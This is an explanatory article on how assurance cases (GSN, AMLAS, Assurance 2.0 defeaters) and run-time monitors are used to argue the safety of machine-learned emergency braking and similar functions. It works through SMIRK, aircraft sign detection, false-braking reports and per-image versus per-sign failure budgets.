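# Assurance Cases and Run-Time Monitors for Machine-Learned Emergency Braking and Similar Safety Functions

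## How a learned emergency brake works and how it fails

Automatic emergency braking is a safety function that applies a vehicle's brakes when a collision is imminent and the driver has not prevented it. Sensors, usually a radar and a camera, observe the road ahead. Software determines whether something is in the way, and a controller commands the brakes. In many recent designs, a neural network detects the obstacles. Engineers train it on a large number of labelled images instead of writing a description of a pedestrian into it. The part of a system whose behaviour comes from training is its learned component.

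Several other safety functions work in a similar way. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, analyses an aircraft system that looks for No Entry signs during taxiing and then warns the crew or brakes. Driverless trains need to detect obstacles on the track, and mobile machines can stop when a camera system detects a person nearby. In each case a wrong output can injure somebody within seconds, and nobody can predict when that will happen by reading the network's millions of parameters. Engineers therefore control the risk with one method before release and another during use.

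An assurance case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers call it a safety case when it concerns only safety. The argument starts with a claim about the whole vehicle, such as that the car brakes for pedestrians in its path and does not brake without cause. The developer breaks that claim into smaller ones about the training data, the network and the tests, until each is supported by a document or measurement that an assessor can inspect. The developer makes the argument before release, so it is partly a prediction of how the system will behave on roads where it has not yet driven.

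A run-time monitor checks the system while it operates and triggers a fallback action when it detects an unsafe condition. The fallback action may be to brake, warn the driver or switch the function off. Some monitors examine the learned component's inputs or outputs, while others measure the distance to the obstacle independently. A monitor can catch only the conditions its designers built it to detect, and it can raise false alarms.

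### From radar echo to brake

Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022), in *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, set out the whole chain for SMIRK, an open pedestrian-braking system that runs in a car simulator. The radar detects an object and reports its distance and relative speed. From these the software calculates the time to collision, which is the time until impact if the vehicle and the obstacle keep their present motion. For a straight approach it is

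time to collision = r / |v|

where r is the distance and v the speed at which the gap closes. Above 4 s, SMIRK does nothing. Below 4 s, it sends the latest camera image to a neural network, which draws a box around anything it classifies as a pedestrian and attaches a confidence score. A score above 0.448 counts as a detection. Two checks follow. A second network measures how far the picture inside the box departs from the training images, and a set of fixed rules throws out physical absurdities such as a flying pedestrian. If the detection survives both, SMIRK brakes at full force. The chain is in series, so a pedestrian whom the radar misses never reaches the network at all.

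At SMIRK's top design speed of 70 km/h (19.4 m/s), the system has about 2.8 s to decide whether to brake for a stationary pedestrian 4 s away. The pedestrian is about 78 m ahead, and the car needs v²/2a, or about 24 m, to stop when braking at 8 m/s². It can therefore travel about 54 m before it must brake, and at ten images a second the system receives about 28 images in that time.

The figure is optimistic. Brakes need a moment to build up force, a wet road lengthens the stopping distance, and a pedestrian who steps out 20 m ahead leaves almost no time to brake. Borg and colleagues tested a similar case, in which the pedestrian started 20 m away and ran towards a car travelling at 16 m/s. SMIRK braked at the first opportunity but still hit the pedestrian at almost full speed, and a more accurate detector could have done little to prevent this.

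The aircraft in Pai's example has less time to detect the sign because a human pilot must react before it brakes. It taxis at up to 15.4 m/s and must detect the sign from at most 85 m away. At top speed, it travels 46 m during the pilot's 3 s reaction time and another 20 m while braking at 6 m/s². That leaves 19 m, or about 1.2 s, for the detector, which bases its verdict on a window of 12 images.

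An emergency brake can also be triggered by how hard the car would have to brake, instead of by time to collision. *GatedVLA with Camera-Based Emergency Braking* (Hiratsuka, Takada and Kawano, 2026) describes such a brake, added to a learned driving system in simulation. Its rule subtracts a 2.5 m stopping gap and the distance covered in 0.4 s of delay from the distance to the obstacle. If g is the remainder and c is the closing speed, the required deceleration is c²/(2g), and the brake acts when this exceeds 3 m/s². For a stationary obstacle at 70 km/h, that happens at about 73 m, close to SMIRK's 78 m. At 30 km/h it happens at about 17 m, whereas a 4 s threshold starts the camera check at 33 m. A fixed time threshold is therefore more cautious at low speed, and in a town it would probably react to many more harmless objects.

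### Missed obstacles and false braking

The system can fail in two ways. It may not brake when a collision is imminent (a missed obstacle), or it may brake hard when there is no real danger ahead (false braking, also called ghost or phantom braking).

A single misjudged image usually doesn't make an emergency brake fail. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car approaches a stopped vehicle. The software that follows objects from image to image loses track of the vehicle only after nine consecutive missed detections, and five more misses lead to a crash.

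Borg and colleagues rate a missed pedestrian as the more severe of the two failures, with a high risk of death, but reason that the driver can still press the brake pedal. They rate false braking as less severe but almost impossible to control, because by the time the driver understands what is happening, the car has already slowed and the vehicle behind may be too close. Their assumption that the driver can make up for a missed pedestrian deserves some caution, because an emergency brake matters most when the driver is not looking.

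Field reports support the second half, at least for hard braking. According to Claims Journal's *U.S. Probes Nissan’s Top Model Over Sudden Unintended Braking* (2019), more than 840 Nissan Rogue drivers complained of emergency braking with nothing ahead, and reports linked the problem to 14 crashes and five injuries. The US road-safety regulator NHTSA has a similar open investigation into about 250,000 Daimler trucks. NHTSA's *Automatic Emergency Braking Errors* (2025) lists 347 reports, of which 24 involve a crash, 13 an alleged injury and one a death. The manufacturer replied that the vast majority of false activations are very brief and slow the truck by about 5 mph.

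NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) closed an inquiry into milder braking, in which Teslas slowed by 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds for no visible reason. The agency had reports from about 25,900 vehicles but identified no collision, because drivers typically overrode the slowing with the accelerator. The fault was in the cruise-control functions, which NHTSA treats as separate from emergency braking. The findings still suggest that the danger of false braking depends heavily on how hard and how long the car brakes.

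A better sensor or a better network can make both failures rare. With a given sensor and network, the designer can only choose the minimum score that counts as a detection. If that minimum is lower, the system detects more real pedestrians but also mistakes more things that resemble them for pedestrians.

In *Radar-Guided Camera Verification for Automatic Emergency Braking*, Akula, Kandhasamy and Ganesan (2026) show the trade-off between missed threats and unnecessary braking on a real golf cart. Their camera check counts the edges in the part of the image where the radar reports an object, and confirms the object if the edge density exceeds a threshold. The check involves no learning and only the threshold varies, so the trade-off is easy to see. They chose a low threshold, and the cart braked for all 33 staged threats but also in all three staged runs without a threat.

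With Hiratsuka and colleagues' first settings, the system braked for cars parked along the kerb, because the box around a car seen at an angle juts out into the lane. The researchers narrowed the corridor in which an object counts as an obstacle to 1.3 m either side of the planned path, and false braking fell. Of the 12 at-fault collisions that remained in one run of 150 scenes, six involved obstacles about 2 m to the side, which entered the narrow corridor too late or never. *Corridor-Based Monitoring and Emergency Braking Decision for Automated Vehicle Safety* (2026) describes a brake meant only as a last resort behind another system. Its designers accepted many misses on crossing traffic to keep false alarms near 1%.

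| System and setting | Real dangers missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Akula and colleagues, threshold 0.025 | 1 of 159 obstacles | 80 of 158 images without an obstacle |
| Akula and colleagues, threshold 0.080 | 29 of 159 | 24 of 158 |
| Hiratsuka and colleagues, widest setting | 5 of 41 collisions | 38 of 62 harmless drives |
| Hiratsuka and colleagues, chosen setting | 12 of 41 | 19 of 62 |
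| Hiratsuka and colleagues, strictest setting | 17 of 41 | 15 of 62 |
| *Corridor-Based Monitoring*, crossing traffic | 8,387 of 34,663 avoidable collisions | 799 of 71,497 harmless crossings |
| SMIRK's network alone, within 80 m | 210 of about 152,000 pedestrian images | 330 in about 158,000 images |
| SMIRK's network with the check against training images | 2,972 of about 152,000 | 23 in about 158,000 |

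The tests differ too much to compare the systems with each other. Hiratsuka and colleagues, for example, count a collision as missed if the brake would not have acted at least a second before impact. Within each system, though, fewer false alarms came with more misses. The check in SMIRK's last two rows is a run-time monitor, and it removed most of the false detections but multiplied the misses by fourteen.

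The choice of setting also depends on what the designer counts as harm. When Hiratsuka and colleagues switched their brake on, scenes with an at-fault collision fell from 35 to 12 out of 150, while scenes where another vehicle hit the car from behind rose from 15 to 25. Their simulator does not count rear-end hits against the car, so tuning for a high score favours braking too often. They say this would be a severe hazard in real traffic.

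### Malfunction and functional insufficiency

A brake can fail because a camera cable works loose, a memory chip corrupts a value, or a programmer has written a minus instead of a plus. ISO 26262, the International Organization for Standardization's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers hazards that arise from such malfunctions in electrical and electronic systems, whether the cause is a random hardware failure or a systematic one such as a design error.

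A brake can also fail when every part works as built. In *Safe AI*, Rueß and Burton (2022) mention manhole covers that produce spurious radar reflections. A new radar of the same type will still pick up these reflections. Engineers call this a functional insufficiency, meaning that the specification, or the performance of some element, is not good enough for the situation. A separate standard, ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), addresses such insufficiencies. It expressly includes emergency intervention systems and excludes the faults covered by ISO 26262.

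The boundary between the two standards is blurred, since ISO (2022) concedes in the introduction to ISO 21448 that a functional insufficiency could be interpreted as a systematic fault. The practical difference is in the remedy. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe and addresses departures from it, but for a pedestrian detector that assumption is in doubt.

Learned components mostly fail in this second way. The computer that runs a network can break like any other, and ISO 26262 still applies to it. But when a healthy computer multiplies the right numbers in the right order and the result is "no pedestrian", there is no broken part to find. The training examples did not pin down the right answer for that image. Pai makes the point precisely. A trained network that no longer learns is deterministic, so an image that it misjudges once it will misjudge every time. Chance enters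 only through the images that the world supplies:

probability of failure = Σ 1(x) · Pr(x)

The sum runs over all possible inputs x. Pr(x) is how often the input occurs, and 1(x) is 1 if the network is wrong on it and 0 if it is right. The same network therefore fails more often in a district where the inputs it gets wrong are more common. The formula also makes the 28 images calculated above less reassuring, because they show the same person in the same light, and a network that misses the first is more likely to miss the next.

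### Design domain and unfamiliar inputs

A failure rate therefore means little unless we know the conditions in which the system will drive. The operational design domain specifies these conditions, including the roads, speeds, weather, light and road users for which the designers intend the function. SMIRK's domain is deliberately very narrow. It covers only single-lane rural roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h, with no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h.

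Whether a failure counts as a defect depends on where the boundary of the system's operating domain is drawn. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, searched a driving simulator for situations in which a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional brake controller failed. They found failures with children, with pedestrians crossing from left to right, and in bad weather. They treat failures inside the domain as real defects, and a failure in extreme fog as a sign that the boundary was not drawn carefully enough. That is reasonable as engineering, but it lets a developer make a defect disappear by shrinking the domain to exclude it, even though vehicles may still meet those conditions on the road.

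An out-of-distribution input is one unlike the data on which the learned component was trained. Such an input can occur while the car is still within its design domain, and the reverse is also possible. Borg and colleagues trained SMIRK's network on three adult figures and a cylinder. When they later placed pyramids on the simulated road, in perfect daylight and well within the domain, the network mistook some of them for pedestrians. Conversely, a car doing 90 km/h on the same road has left the domain, but its camera images still closely resemble the training data.

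Unfamiliar inputs do not always cause errors. The training images contained no children, yet SMIRK detected children within 80 m in 99.4% of the images. Some errors also occur on inputs the designers expected. The data requirements called for partly visible pedestrians, but the network still missed the pedestrian in 165 of the 1,031 test images in which a pedestrian touched the edge of the frame.

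## How an assurance case is built before release

An assurance case records the developer's reasons for deciding that a car is or isn't fit for release. The developer has to make this decision even when they know the network misses some pedestrians at the edge of the frame.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A claim is a statement that is either true or false, such as "the network detects at least 93% of pedestrians within 80 m". Evidence is a record that establishes a fact, such as a test report. The argument is the reasoning that leads from the evidence to the claim. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines these terms similarly.

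An assurance case needs an argument because the evidence always covers less than the claim. A test report shows that a network found the pedestrians in a particular set of images. To conclude that it will find pedestrians on the road, the developer must also claim that the images resemble the road and that the car will run the same network. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Every claim also has a context, such as the operational design domain. An assumption is a statement the developer relies on without proving, often because another team is responsible for it.

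Engineers usually draw all this as a tree, most often in Goal Structuring Notation (GSN). In GSN a claim is a goal, drawn as a rectangle. A strategy explains how a goal breaks down into smaller goals, and a solution points to a piece of evidence. Contexts and assumptions sit beside the goals they qualify. This tree simplifies the argument that Borg and colleagues drew up for SMIRK:

```
GOAL 1  The pedestrian recogniser meets its safety requirements
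 |        context:    rural road, clear daylight, up to 70 km/h,
 |                    at most one pedestrian
 |        assumption: the hazard analysis found the right requirements
 |
 +-- STRATEGY  Treat each way of failing separately
      |
      +-- GOAL 2  It identifies pedestrians whenever the time
      |   |       to collision is below 4 s
      |   +-- SOLUTION  results on images the developers never used
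      |
      +-- GOAL 3  It rejects objects unlike the training data
      |   +-- SOLUTION  anomaly detector and its test results
      |
      +-- GOAL 4  Goals 2 and 3 correctly express what the
          |       recogniser must do for the car to be safe
          +-- SOLUTION  record of a formal inspection
```

Without Goal 4, which is easy to overlook, the tests could measure the wrong thing, and the car could be dangerous even if the network passed them all.

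### The six stages of AMLAS

GSN gives a developer the shapes but not the goals to write in them. For learned components, the University of York's AMLAS method (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems) supplies the goals. It consists of argument patterns, which are GSN trees with blanks for the details of a particular system, and six stages of work that produce those details. The stages run alongside development, and a bad result at one stage can send the developer back to an earlier one. Borg and colleagues used the 2021 version:

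| Stage | What goes in | What comes out | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Safety requirements for the whole system; descriptions of the system, its environment and the learned component | The safety requirements that fall to the learned component | The component meets its share of the requirements in the stated environment |
| 2. Requirements | The component's share of the requirements | Measurable requirements for the network; results of a review | The measurable requirements correctly express the original ones |
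| 3. Data | Measurable requirements | Data requirements and their justification; development, test and verification data; a log of how the data arose; validation results | The data are sufficient to train and check the network |
| 4. Learning | Measurable requirements; development and test data | The network; a log of design decisions; internal test results | The development of the network was sound |
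| 5. Verification | The network; measurable requirements; verification data | Verification results and log | The network meets its requirements on data that played no part in its development |
| 6. Deployment | The network; system requirements and descriptions; operational scenarios | Integration test results; a log of erroneous behaviour | The requirements still hold when the network runs inside the car |

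The method calls for 34 artefacts. Twelve are the blank patterns and the completed arguments, and the other 22 are descriptions, requirements, data sets, logs and results. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) presents a newer version that adds two artefacts to the deployment stage, for a total of 36.

Paterson and colleagues illustrate the stages with a network that detects stop signs. Scoping starts with the number of stop signs that a careful and competent driver might miss in 1,000 miles. The developer then needs to know how many signs the car will pass in that distance and how many camera images it will take of each. Paterson and colleagues arrive at three requirements but do not show the arithmetic. The detector must be right in 95% of images within 80 m of a sign, must report a non-existent sign in fewer than 1% of images,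 and must place each sign within 1.2 m of its true position.

In the requirements stage they replace these three limits with a single score, a mean average precision of at least 0.90. The score combines the share of signs found, the share of detections that are correct and how well the boxes fit. It is convenient for engineers who train networks, but a network with well-fitting boxes could probably reach 0.90 and still miss too many signs. The developer therefore has to show that any network that reaches 0.90 also meets the three limits.

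The data must be relevant, complete, balanced and accurate. In the example, the images come from Germany but the car will drive in Britain, so the developers have to remove signs that do not exist on British roads. Heavy rain is rare in the images, so they add synthetic images of it. Verification data, however, need not be balanced, and Paterson and colleagues want the verifiers to collect difficult cases on purpose, such as a half-hidden sign in fog at dusk. Mathematical proof can supplement the tests, but current techniques do not scale to many industrial networks.

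Deployment is a separate stage because the network in the car may differ slightly from the one that passed the tests. A small on-board computer may have to store the network's parameters at lower precision, which can make the network less accurate. Paterson and colleagues would repeat the verification on the actual hardware and ask for a plan to monitor the assumptions once the car is in use.

AMLAS covers only the learned component and assumes that the hazard analysis of the whole vehicle is correct. Paterson and colleagues recommend combining AMLAS with a standard for the wider system, such as ISO 21448. They also list the choice of precise safety metrics as an open question.

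### SMIRK's requirements and data

SMIRK's top requirement is to brake if and only if a collision with a pedestrian is imminent. The "if" rules out missed pedestrians and the "only if" rules out false braking. Borg and colleagues turned this into two requirements for the learned component. It must identify the pedestrian whenever the radar reports a time to collision below 4 s, and it must reject objects that do not resemble the training data. They then set numerical limits, shown here with the results for the complete component:

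| Quantity | Limit | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate within 80 m | at least 93% | 94.4% |
| Miss rate within 50 m | at most 7% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | at most 0.1% | 0.015% |
| Five-image sequences with two or more misses, within 80 m | at most 1% in the requirement, 3% in the test | 2.3% |
| Error in the pedestrian's position | at most 50 cm | at most 12.8 cm |
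| Processing speed | at least 10 images a second | 51.6 ms for the slowest image |

The network alone produced false positives in 0.21% of images, and it met the limit only with its anomaly detector, a run-time monitor.

Borg and colleagues give inconsistent limits for sequences. Their requirement is that 99% of five-image sequences contain no more than one miss, so at most 1% may contain two or more. When they report the results, however, they apply a limit of 3%. The component's rate was 2.3%, which is within that limit but above the 1% that the requirement allows.

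The origin of the limits is a more serious weakness. Borg and colleagues took the 93% from a worked example in the AMLAS guidance and drew on earlier research for the limits on misses and false positives. They checked that 93% was workable for SMIRK but did not derive it from the number of deaths or injuries that society would accept. Their case can therefore show that SMIRK stays within its limits, but it gives little reason to think the limits are strict enough.

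SMIRK's narrow operational design domain allowed its developers to finish a complete assurance case. Even "pedestrian" has a restricted meaning, since SMIRK need not detect people sitting or lying on the road.

Scripts run in the simulator generate all the images. Eight figures (six adults in ordinary clothes, a child and a construction worker) each appear in 616 scenarios, for a total of 4,928. In 560 of each figure's scenarios, the pedestrian crosses the road from either side, at one of four speeds, seven angles and ten distances. In the other 56, the pedestrian moves along the road, towards the car or away from it. Another 100 scenarios show spheres, cubes, cones, pyramids and cylinders crossing the road.

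Borg and colleagues split the data by figure rather than at random. Three adults and the cylinder went into the development data, two other adults with the sphere and the cone into the internal test data, and the remaining adult, the child, the construction worker, the cube and the pyramid into the verification data. They set the confidence threshold so that the network produced false positives in 0.1% of the development images. The rate rose to 0.42% on the internal test data, which contained cones and spheres that were absent from the development data. A random split would have put every shape in every set and probably hidden this increase.

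Engineers from the company Infotiv, who had no part in building the network, ran the verification on 208,884 images. They were not independent of the project, however, because Infotiv belonged to the same research consortium and its staff are among the paper's authors. The project also held two formal inspections, in which reviewers from all the partner organisations read the requirements and the data specification line by line. One inspection led to two new requirements, that SMIRK detect pedestrians of any size and of any appearance.

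### The system tests

Tests on single images cannot show whether the car stops in time, so Borg and colleagues also ran the whole system in the simulator. They varied the pedestrian's appearance, speed, direction and starting point, as well as the car's speed, which gave 2,430 combinations. They chose 25 of these so that every pair of values occurred together at least once. In another 13 scenarios, a basic shape crossed the road instead of a pedestrian. They then repeated all 38 scenarios with random changes of up to 10% in the numerical values.

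SMIRK braked in all 25 pedestrian scenarios and avoided a collision in 23, and it never braked for a shape. In one collision, the running pedestrian described earlier started 20 m away, and the car hardly slowed from 16 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 15 m away and walked diagonally towards the car, which slowed from 11 m/s to 3.1 m/s before the impact.

Both pedestrians started very close, and the network recognised them in the first image it received, but the short distance does not fully explain the collisions. At the braking rate of 8 m/s² assumed earlier, immediate braking would have cut the speed in the first collision to about 3.4 m/s. In the second, the car would have stopped in less than 8 m. The brakes must therefore have acted later or more weakly. Borg and colleagues report that no time passed between the radar's trigger and the brake command in any of the 25 tests.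 They do not list how far away the pedestrian was when the radar triggered, so it is hard to tell whether the radar, the brakes or the set-up of the scenario was responsible.

Both collisions count as passes because the test requires only that SMIRK start to brake. This criterion is defensible, since no brake can prevent every collision, but it means SMIRK can pass all its system tests without avoiding every collision.

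Several of the project's lessons concern how to interpret such results. The testers score an image by dividing the area where the predicted box and the true box overlap by the total area the two boxes cover, and they record a false positive if the result is below 0.5. A box around only the upper half of a pedestrian can count as a false positive, even though the car would be right to brake. On the internal test data, all 13 false positives that remained within 80 m were real pedestrians in badly fitting boxes. Borg and colleagues had to explain this repeatedly within their own team, and they reserve the term "ghost braking" for the behaviour of the whole car.

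The simulator also limits what the tests can show about false braking. Only scripted objects appear on the simulated road, so the network was never shown a dog, a dustbin or a roadside poster. All the shapes share one simple radar signature and all the pedestrians share another, and Borg and colleagues accept that more realistic signatures might have changed the results.

Another of their lessons is that the whole team should agree on the measure used to choose among trained networks, because it determines which kinds of error matter most. By default, the software they used ranks networks mainly by how tightly the boxes fit. They replaced this with a simpler measure that uses only the 0.5 overlap, because an assessor can understand it more easily.

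The companies involved were so wary of liability that the project largely removed the record of which partner had done what, although an assessor of a real car would want that record.

### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

A defeater is a stated reason to doubt a claim in an assurance case. An undercutting defeater is a reason to think that the evidence does not justify the claim. For SMIRK, an example would be that the verification images come from the same simulator as the training images. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think that the claim is false, such as the 2.3% of sequences with repeated misses. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) also lists other sources of doubt to look for, including personal bias and hazards missing from the case.

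Most safety engineers already look for such doubts, but often informally. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) proposes making the search systematic and recording it in the case, much as engineers keep a log of hazards. Under this approach, a case is acceptable only when its authors have dealt with every doubt they identified and no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Some uncertainty always remains, but someone must examine it and decide to accept it.

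They also want each step of the argument to be deductive, which means that the smaller claims, if true, guarantee the larger one. In many cases the smaller claims only make the larger one likely. The stricter rule can expose missing claims, as SMIRK's two requirements show. Suppose a pedestrian walks towards the road and stops at the kerb. The radar has predicted a collision, the network correctly recognises a pedestrian, and SMIRK brakes hard for no reason. The learned component has met both its requirements, yet the car has violated the top requirement. SMIRK's design domain excludes this case because it covers only pedestrians who keep a constant speed and direction. A developer using the same argument for a city street would need another claim to cover it.

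Bloomfield and Rushby judge evidence by whether it can distinguish a true claim from a false one. Among the measures they discuss is

weight = (P(e | c) − P(e | not c)) / (P(e | c) + P(e | not c))

where P(e | c) is the probability of seeing the evidence e if the claim c is true, and P(e | not c) is its probability if the claim is false. A weight near 1 means strong evidence, a weight near 0 means the evidence is almost worthless, and a negative weight counts against the claim.

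For example, suppose we treat SMIRK's 25 successful brakings as independent encounters, and the claim is that SMIRK fails to brake in one encounter in 1,000. If the claim is true, the chance of 25 successes is 0.975. If SMIRK instead failed in one encounter in ten, the chance would be only 0.072, which gives a weight of 0.86. If it failed in one in 100, the chance would be 0.778 and the weight would fall to 0.11. The tests are therefore good evidence against a failure rate of one in ten but poor evidence against one in 100. In practice, Bloomfield and Rushby mostly recommend rough judgements such as "low" and "high", because few people can estimate these probabilities well.

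Confidence in the top claim also falls as an argument grows. If the steps are deductive and the claims at the bottom are independent, confidence in the top claim is the product of the confidence in each bottom claim. Twenty such claims at 95% each give 36%. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a study of 12 more elaborate ways to calculate confidence, all of which could give implausible results.

When someone raises a defeater, the developer can show that it is mistaken, change the system or the argument to remove it, or accept it as remaining risk. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applies Assurance 2.0 to a claim that monitoring detects every new cyber attack within a day. The developer might be able to accept a small doubt about detection speed as remaining risk, but the top claim fails if a doubt is significant and nobody can reduce it.

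Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest a countercase, in which a different team argues that the system is unsafe. That team has the easier job, because it needs only one strong defeater.

### Confirmation bias and paperwork

The people who write an assurance case usually want the product to go on sale. They start from the conclusion that it is safe and look for support, which makes them prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to read information as favouring what one already believes. *CoDefeater* (2024), which explores whether language models can suggest defeaters, gives the crash of a Nimrod as an example. The Nimrod, a British military aircraft, caught fire in the air in 2006 although it had a safety case.

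A related complaint is that the case becomes paperwork. Chen, Elizebeth and colleagues (2025) observe in *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* that engineers sometimes draw the GSN tree to document decisions they have already made. The notation does not help much, since a neat tree can rest on poor evidence. Cases also grow long. Borg and colleagues found the case considerable in size even for SMIRK, a research system that brakes for one pedestrian on an empty road.

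Outside review is the usual safeguard against bias. Bloomfield and Rushby agree that good reviewers help, but point out that their reviews tend to come late and infrequently, so they propose looking for defeaters at every step. They think this would also shorten the paperwork, because authors who know which doubts matter need not add evidence "just in case". As of 2020, they had not yet evaluated how useful countercases are in practice.

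Defeaters are only a partial remedy, because somebody has to think of them. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) warns that without a systematic method, the search for them can suffer from the same confirmation bias, depend on who is reviewing, and become superficial. It proposes a catalogue of the kinds of defeater that appear in the literature, which should help with familiar doubts but probably less with a new kind of failure.

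SMIRK offers some evidence for both sides. The inspection added requirements the authors had missed, so writing the case changed the system's specification. But neither the authors nor the verifiers seem to have noticed that the test used a looser limit than the requirement. Outsiders can find that mismatch only because Borg and colleagues published the whole case, which manufacturers have commercial and legal reasons not to do. The objection seems strongest where the authors work alone and nobody outside the company sees the result.

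### Recent extensions

Chen and colleagues, who work at the University of Warwick and the self-driving company Wayve, address the risk that the writer of an assurance case forgets something. They divide the safety argument into requirements, testing and operation after release, and then into 15 stages of work. For each stage they consider six factors: the people, the tools, the methods, the materials (such as data), the organisation and its surroundings, and the measurements used to check the other five. This gives at least 90 places where a claim belongs. The grid makes it hard to leave out a whole topic, such as the training of the people who label images, but it doesn't identify the hazards that belong in each place, and it may increase the paperwork. To save effort, Chen and colleagues collect the entries in spreadsheets, which software could later use to draw the diagrams.

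They also criticise AMLAS for relying on manual work and for not fully covering systems that keep learning in use. Lee and colleagues raise a related difficulty with systems built on another company's AI model. The supplier may change the model without the system owner's control, and the evidence then describes a model no longer in use. A carmaker that bought its pedestrian detector from such a supplier would need to control the updates or repeat the tests after each one.

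Some newer driving systems use a vision-language-action (VLA) model, which takes in camera images and text and produces driving actions. A passenger can tell such a car to turn, overtake or reverse. The car may obey an order to reverse while somebody is standing behind it, a hazard that SMIRK does not have. *Safety Case Patterns for VLA-based driving systems* (Yu, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2026) proposes two GSN patterns for these systems, one for arguing that the car rejects dangerous instructions and one for arguing that it accepts safe ones. Like the "if and only if" in SMIRK's top requirement, the pair guards against a system that looks safe because it refuses everything.

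Whether an instruction is dangerous depends on the situation, so Yu and colleagues break both claims down by what the car is doing, such as crossing an intersection, changing lanes or slowing down. An instruction to accelerate may be harmless on an empty road but deadly when the car is slowing for a pedestrian. The usual hazard analysis lists only what can go wrong, so they add a list of safe instructions and their expected outcomes.

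They tried the patterns on SimLingo, a driving model that runs in a simulator. The work is at an early stage, and they leave ambiguous and deliberately misleading instructions for later. They argue that the car must accept safe instructions because SimLingo needs to do so to reach its destination without collecting too many penalty points. This reason is rather weak. For a real car, a better one would be that ignoring a sensible instruction, such as "stop", can injure somebody.

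## How low the failure rate must be and how much testing can show it

SMIRK's developers took their 93% detection limit from a worked example, so their assurance case could not show that the limit was strict enough. Pai instead starts with how often a failure may affect the whole aircraft and derives from it how often the neural network may miss a sign in a single image.

### From flight hours to images

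US guidance for small aeroplanes allows a minor failure once in 1,000 flight hours on average, or 10⁻³ per flight hour. A minor failure slightly reduces the safety margin or slightly adds to the crew's work. Pai classes a missing No Entry alert as minor because the pilots look out for the signs anyway and need the alert only if they are distracted.

The classification determines how much assurance a function needs. In a related case study, the TUM Institute of Flight System Dynamics' *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*, a sign detector that only informs the pilot needs assurance level D, the second lowest of five. It needs level C if it can stop the aircraft, and level A or B on an unmanned aircraft. Pai's calculation covers only the alert, so the automatic braking would probably need a stricter limit.

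Engineers use a fault tree, a diagram of the failures that can lead to the unwanted event, to divide the allowance among the parts of the system. Conventional fault trees leave out software errors, which engineers control through a rigorous development process. Pai includes the network's misses because they have a meaningful probability, which depends on how often the difficult images occur.

*Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System* (Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues, 2024) gives the budgets. An average flight lasts four hours, so the limit for the aircraft is 4×10⁻³ per flight. The learned component may use a tenth of this, or 4×10⁻⁴. An average flight passes two No Entry signs, which halves the figure to 2×10⁻⁴, or one missed sign in 5,000. Pai states this limit per taxi operation, but the halving makes sense only if it applies to each sign.

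At top speed, the pilot's reaction time and the braking distance leave the network about 1.2 s to detect the sign. At about ten images a second, that gives it 12 chances.

Pai's rule confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least six of the 12 images, in any order. The component therefore misses the sign if the network misses it in seven or more. If p is the chance of a miss in one image, and the images are independent of each other,

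P(sign missed) = Σ C(12, k) · pᵏ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ᵏ, summed over k = 7 to 12

where C(12, k) is the number of ways to choose k images out of 12. The result reaches 2×10⁻⁴ when p is 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1 to leave a margin, and at that rate the component misses about 5 signs in 100,000.

The demand on the network depends on the confirmation threshold. If the rule required seven detections, p could be at most about 0.08, and if it required five, at most about 0.17. The lower threshold would let a weaker network pass, but it would also confirm more signs that do not exist. Pai considers only scenes in which a sign is present and acknowledges that leaving out false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

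### When successive images fail together

It may seem surprising that a network can miss one image in ten and still be good enough. This is possible only because the formula treats the images as independent. Suppose the network still misses 10% of all images, but the misses come in runs, as they would if glare hid the sign for a moment. A simple model, in which the outcome for each image depends only on the one before, gives these results for Pai's window:

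| How the misses occur | Signs missed |
|---|---|
| Independently | 5 in 100,000 |
| In runs of two images on average | about 1 in 90 |
| In runs of five images on average | about 1 in 17 |
| In all 12 images or none | 1 in 10 |

A run of two images lasts a fifth of a second, but it makes missed signs about 200 times as common as they would be with independent errors, and about 50 times as common as the target allows.

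If one sign in 5,000 is so dirty that the network misses it in every image, these signs alone account for all the missed signs allowed. They raise the average miss rate per image by only 0.0002, which a test on individual images would hardly reveal.

Pai acknowledges that successive images are correlated, but argues that the formula only sets the requirements and that engineers must verify the finished component on realistic, correlated sequences. This argument is reasonable but incomplete. Pai also argues that random errors lie between perfect behaviour and consistent failure, which makes the requirements a tolerable worst case. The network in the last row of the table is a counterexample, because it meets the limit of 0.1 per image but misses signs 500 times as often as the target allows. Engineers therefore have to test the limit per sign directly.

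There is good evidence that real errors persist. Berk, Kroll and colleagues (2017), in *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors*, attribute runs of errors to causes that last a few seconds, such as low sun, a gust of rain or an object that reflects poorly. Software that tracks objects from image to image still often treats detections as independent, an assumption that *Vehicular Multi-object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (2019) describes as unrealistic for detectors that update frequently.

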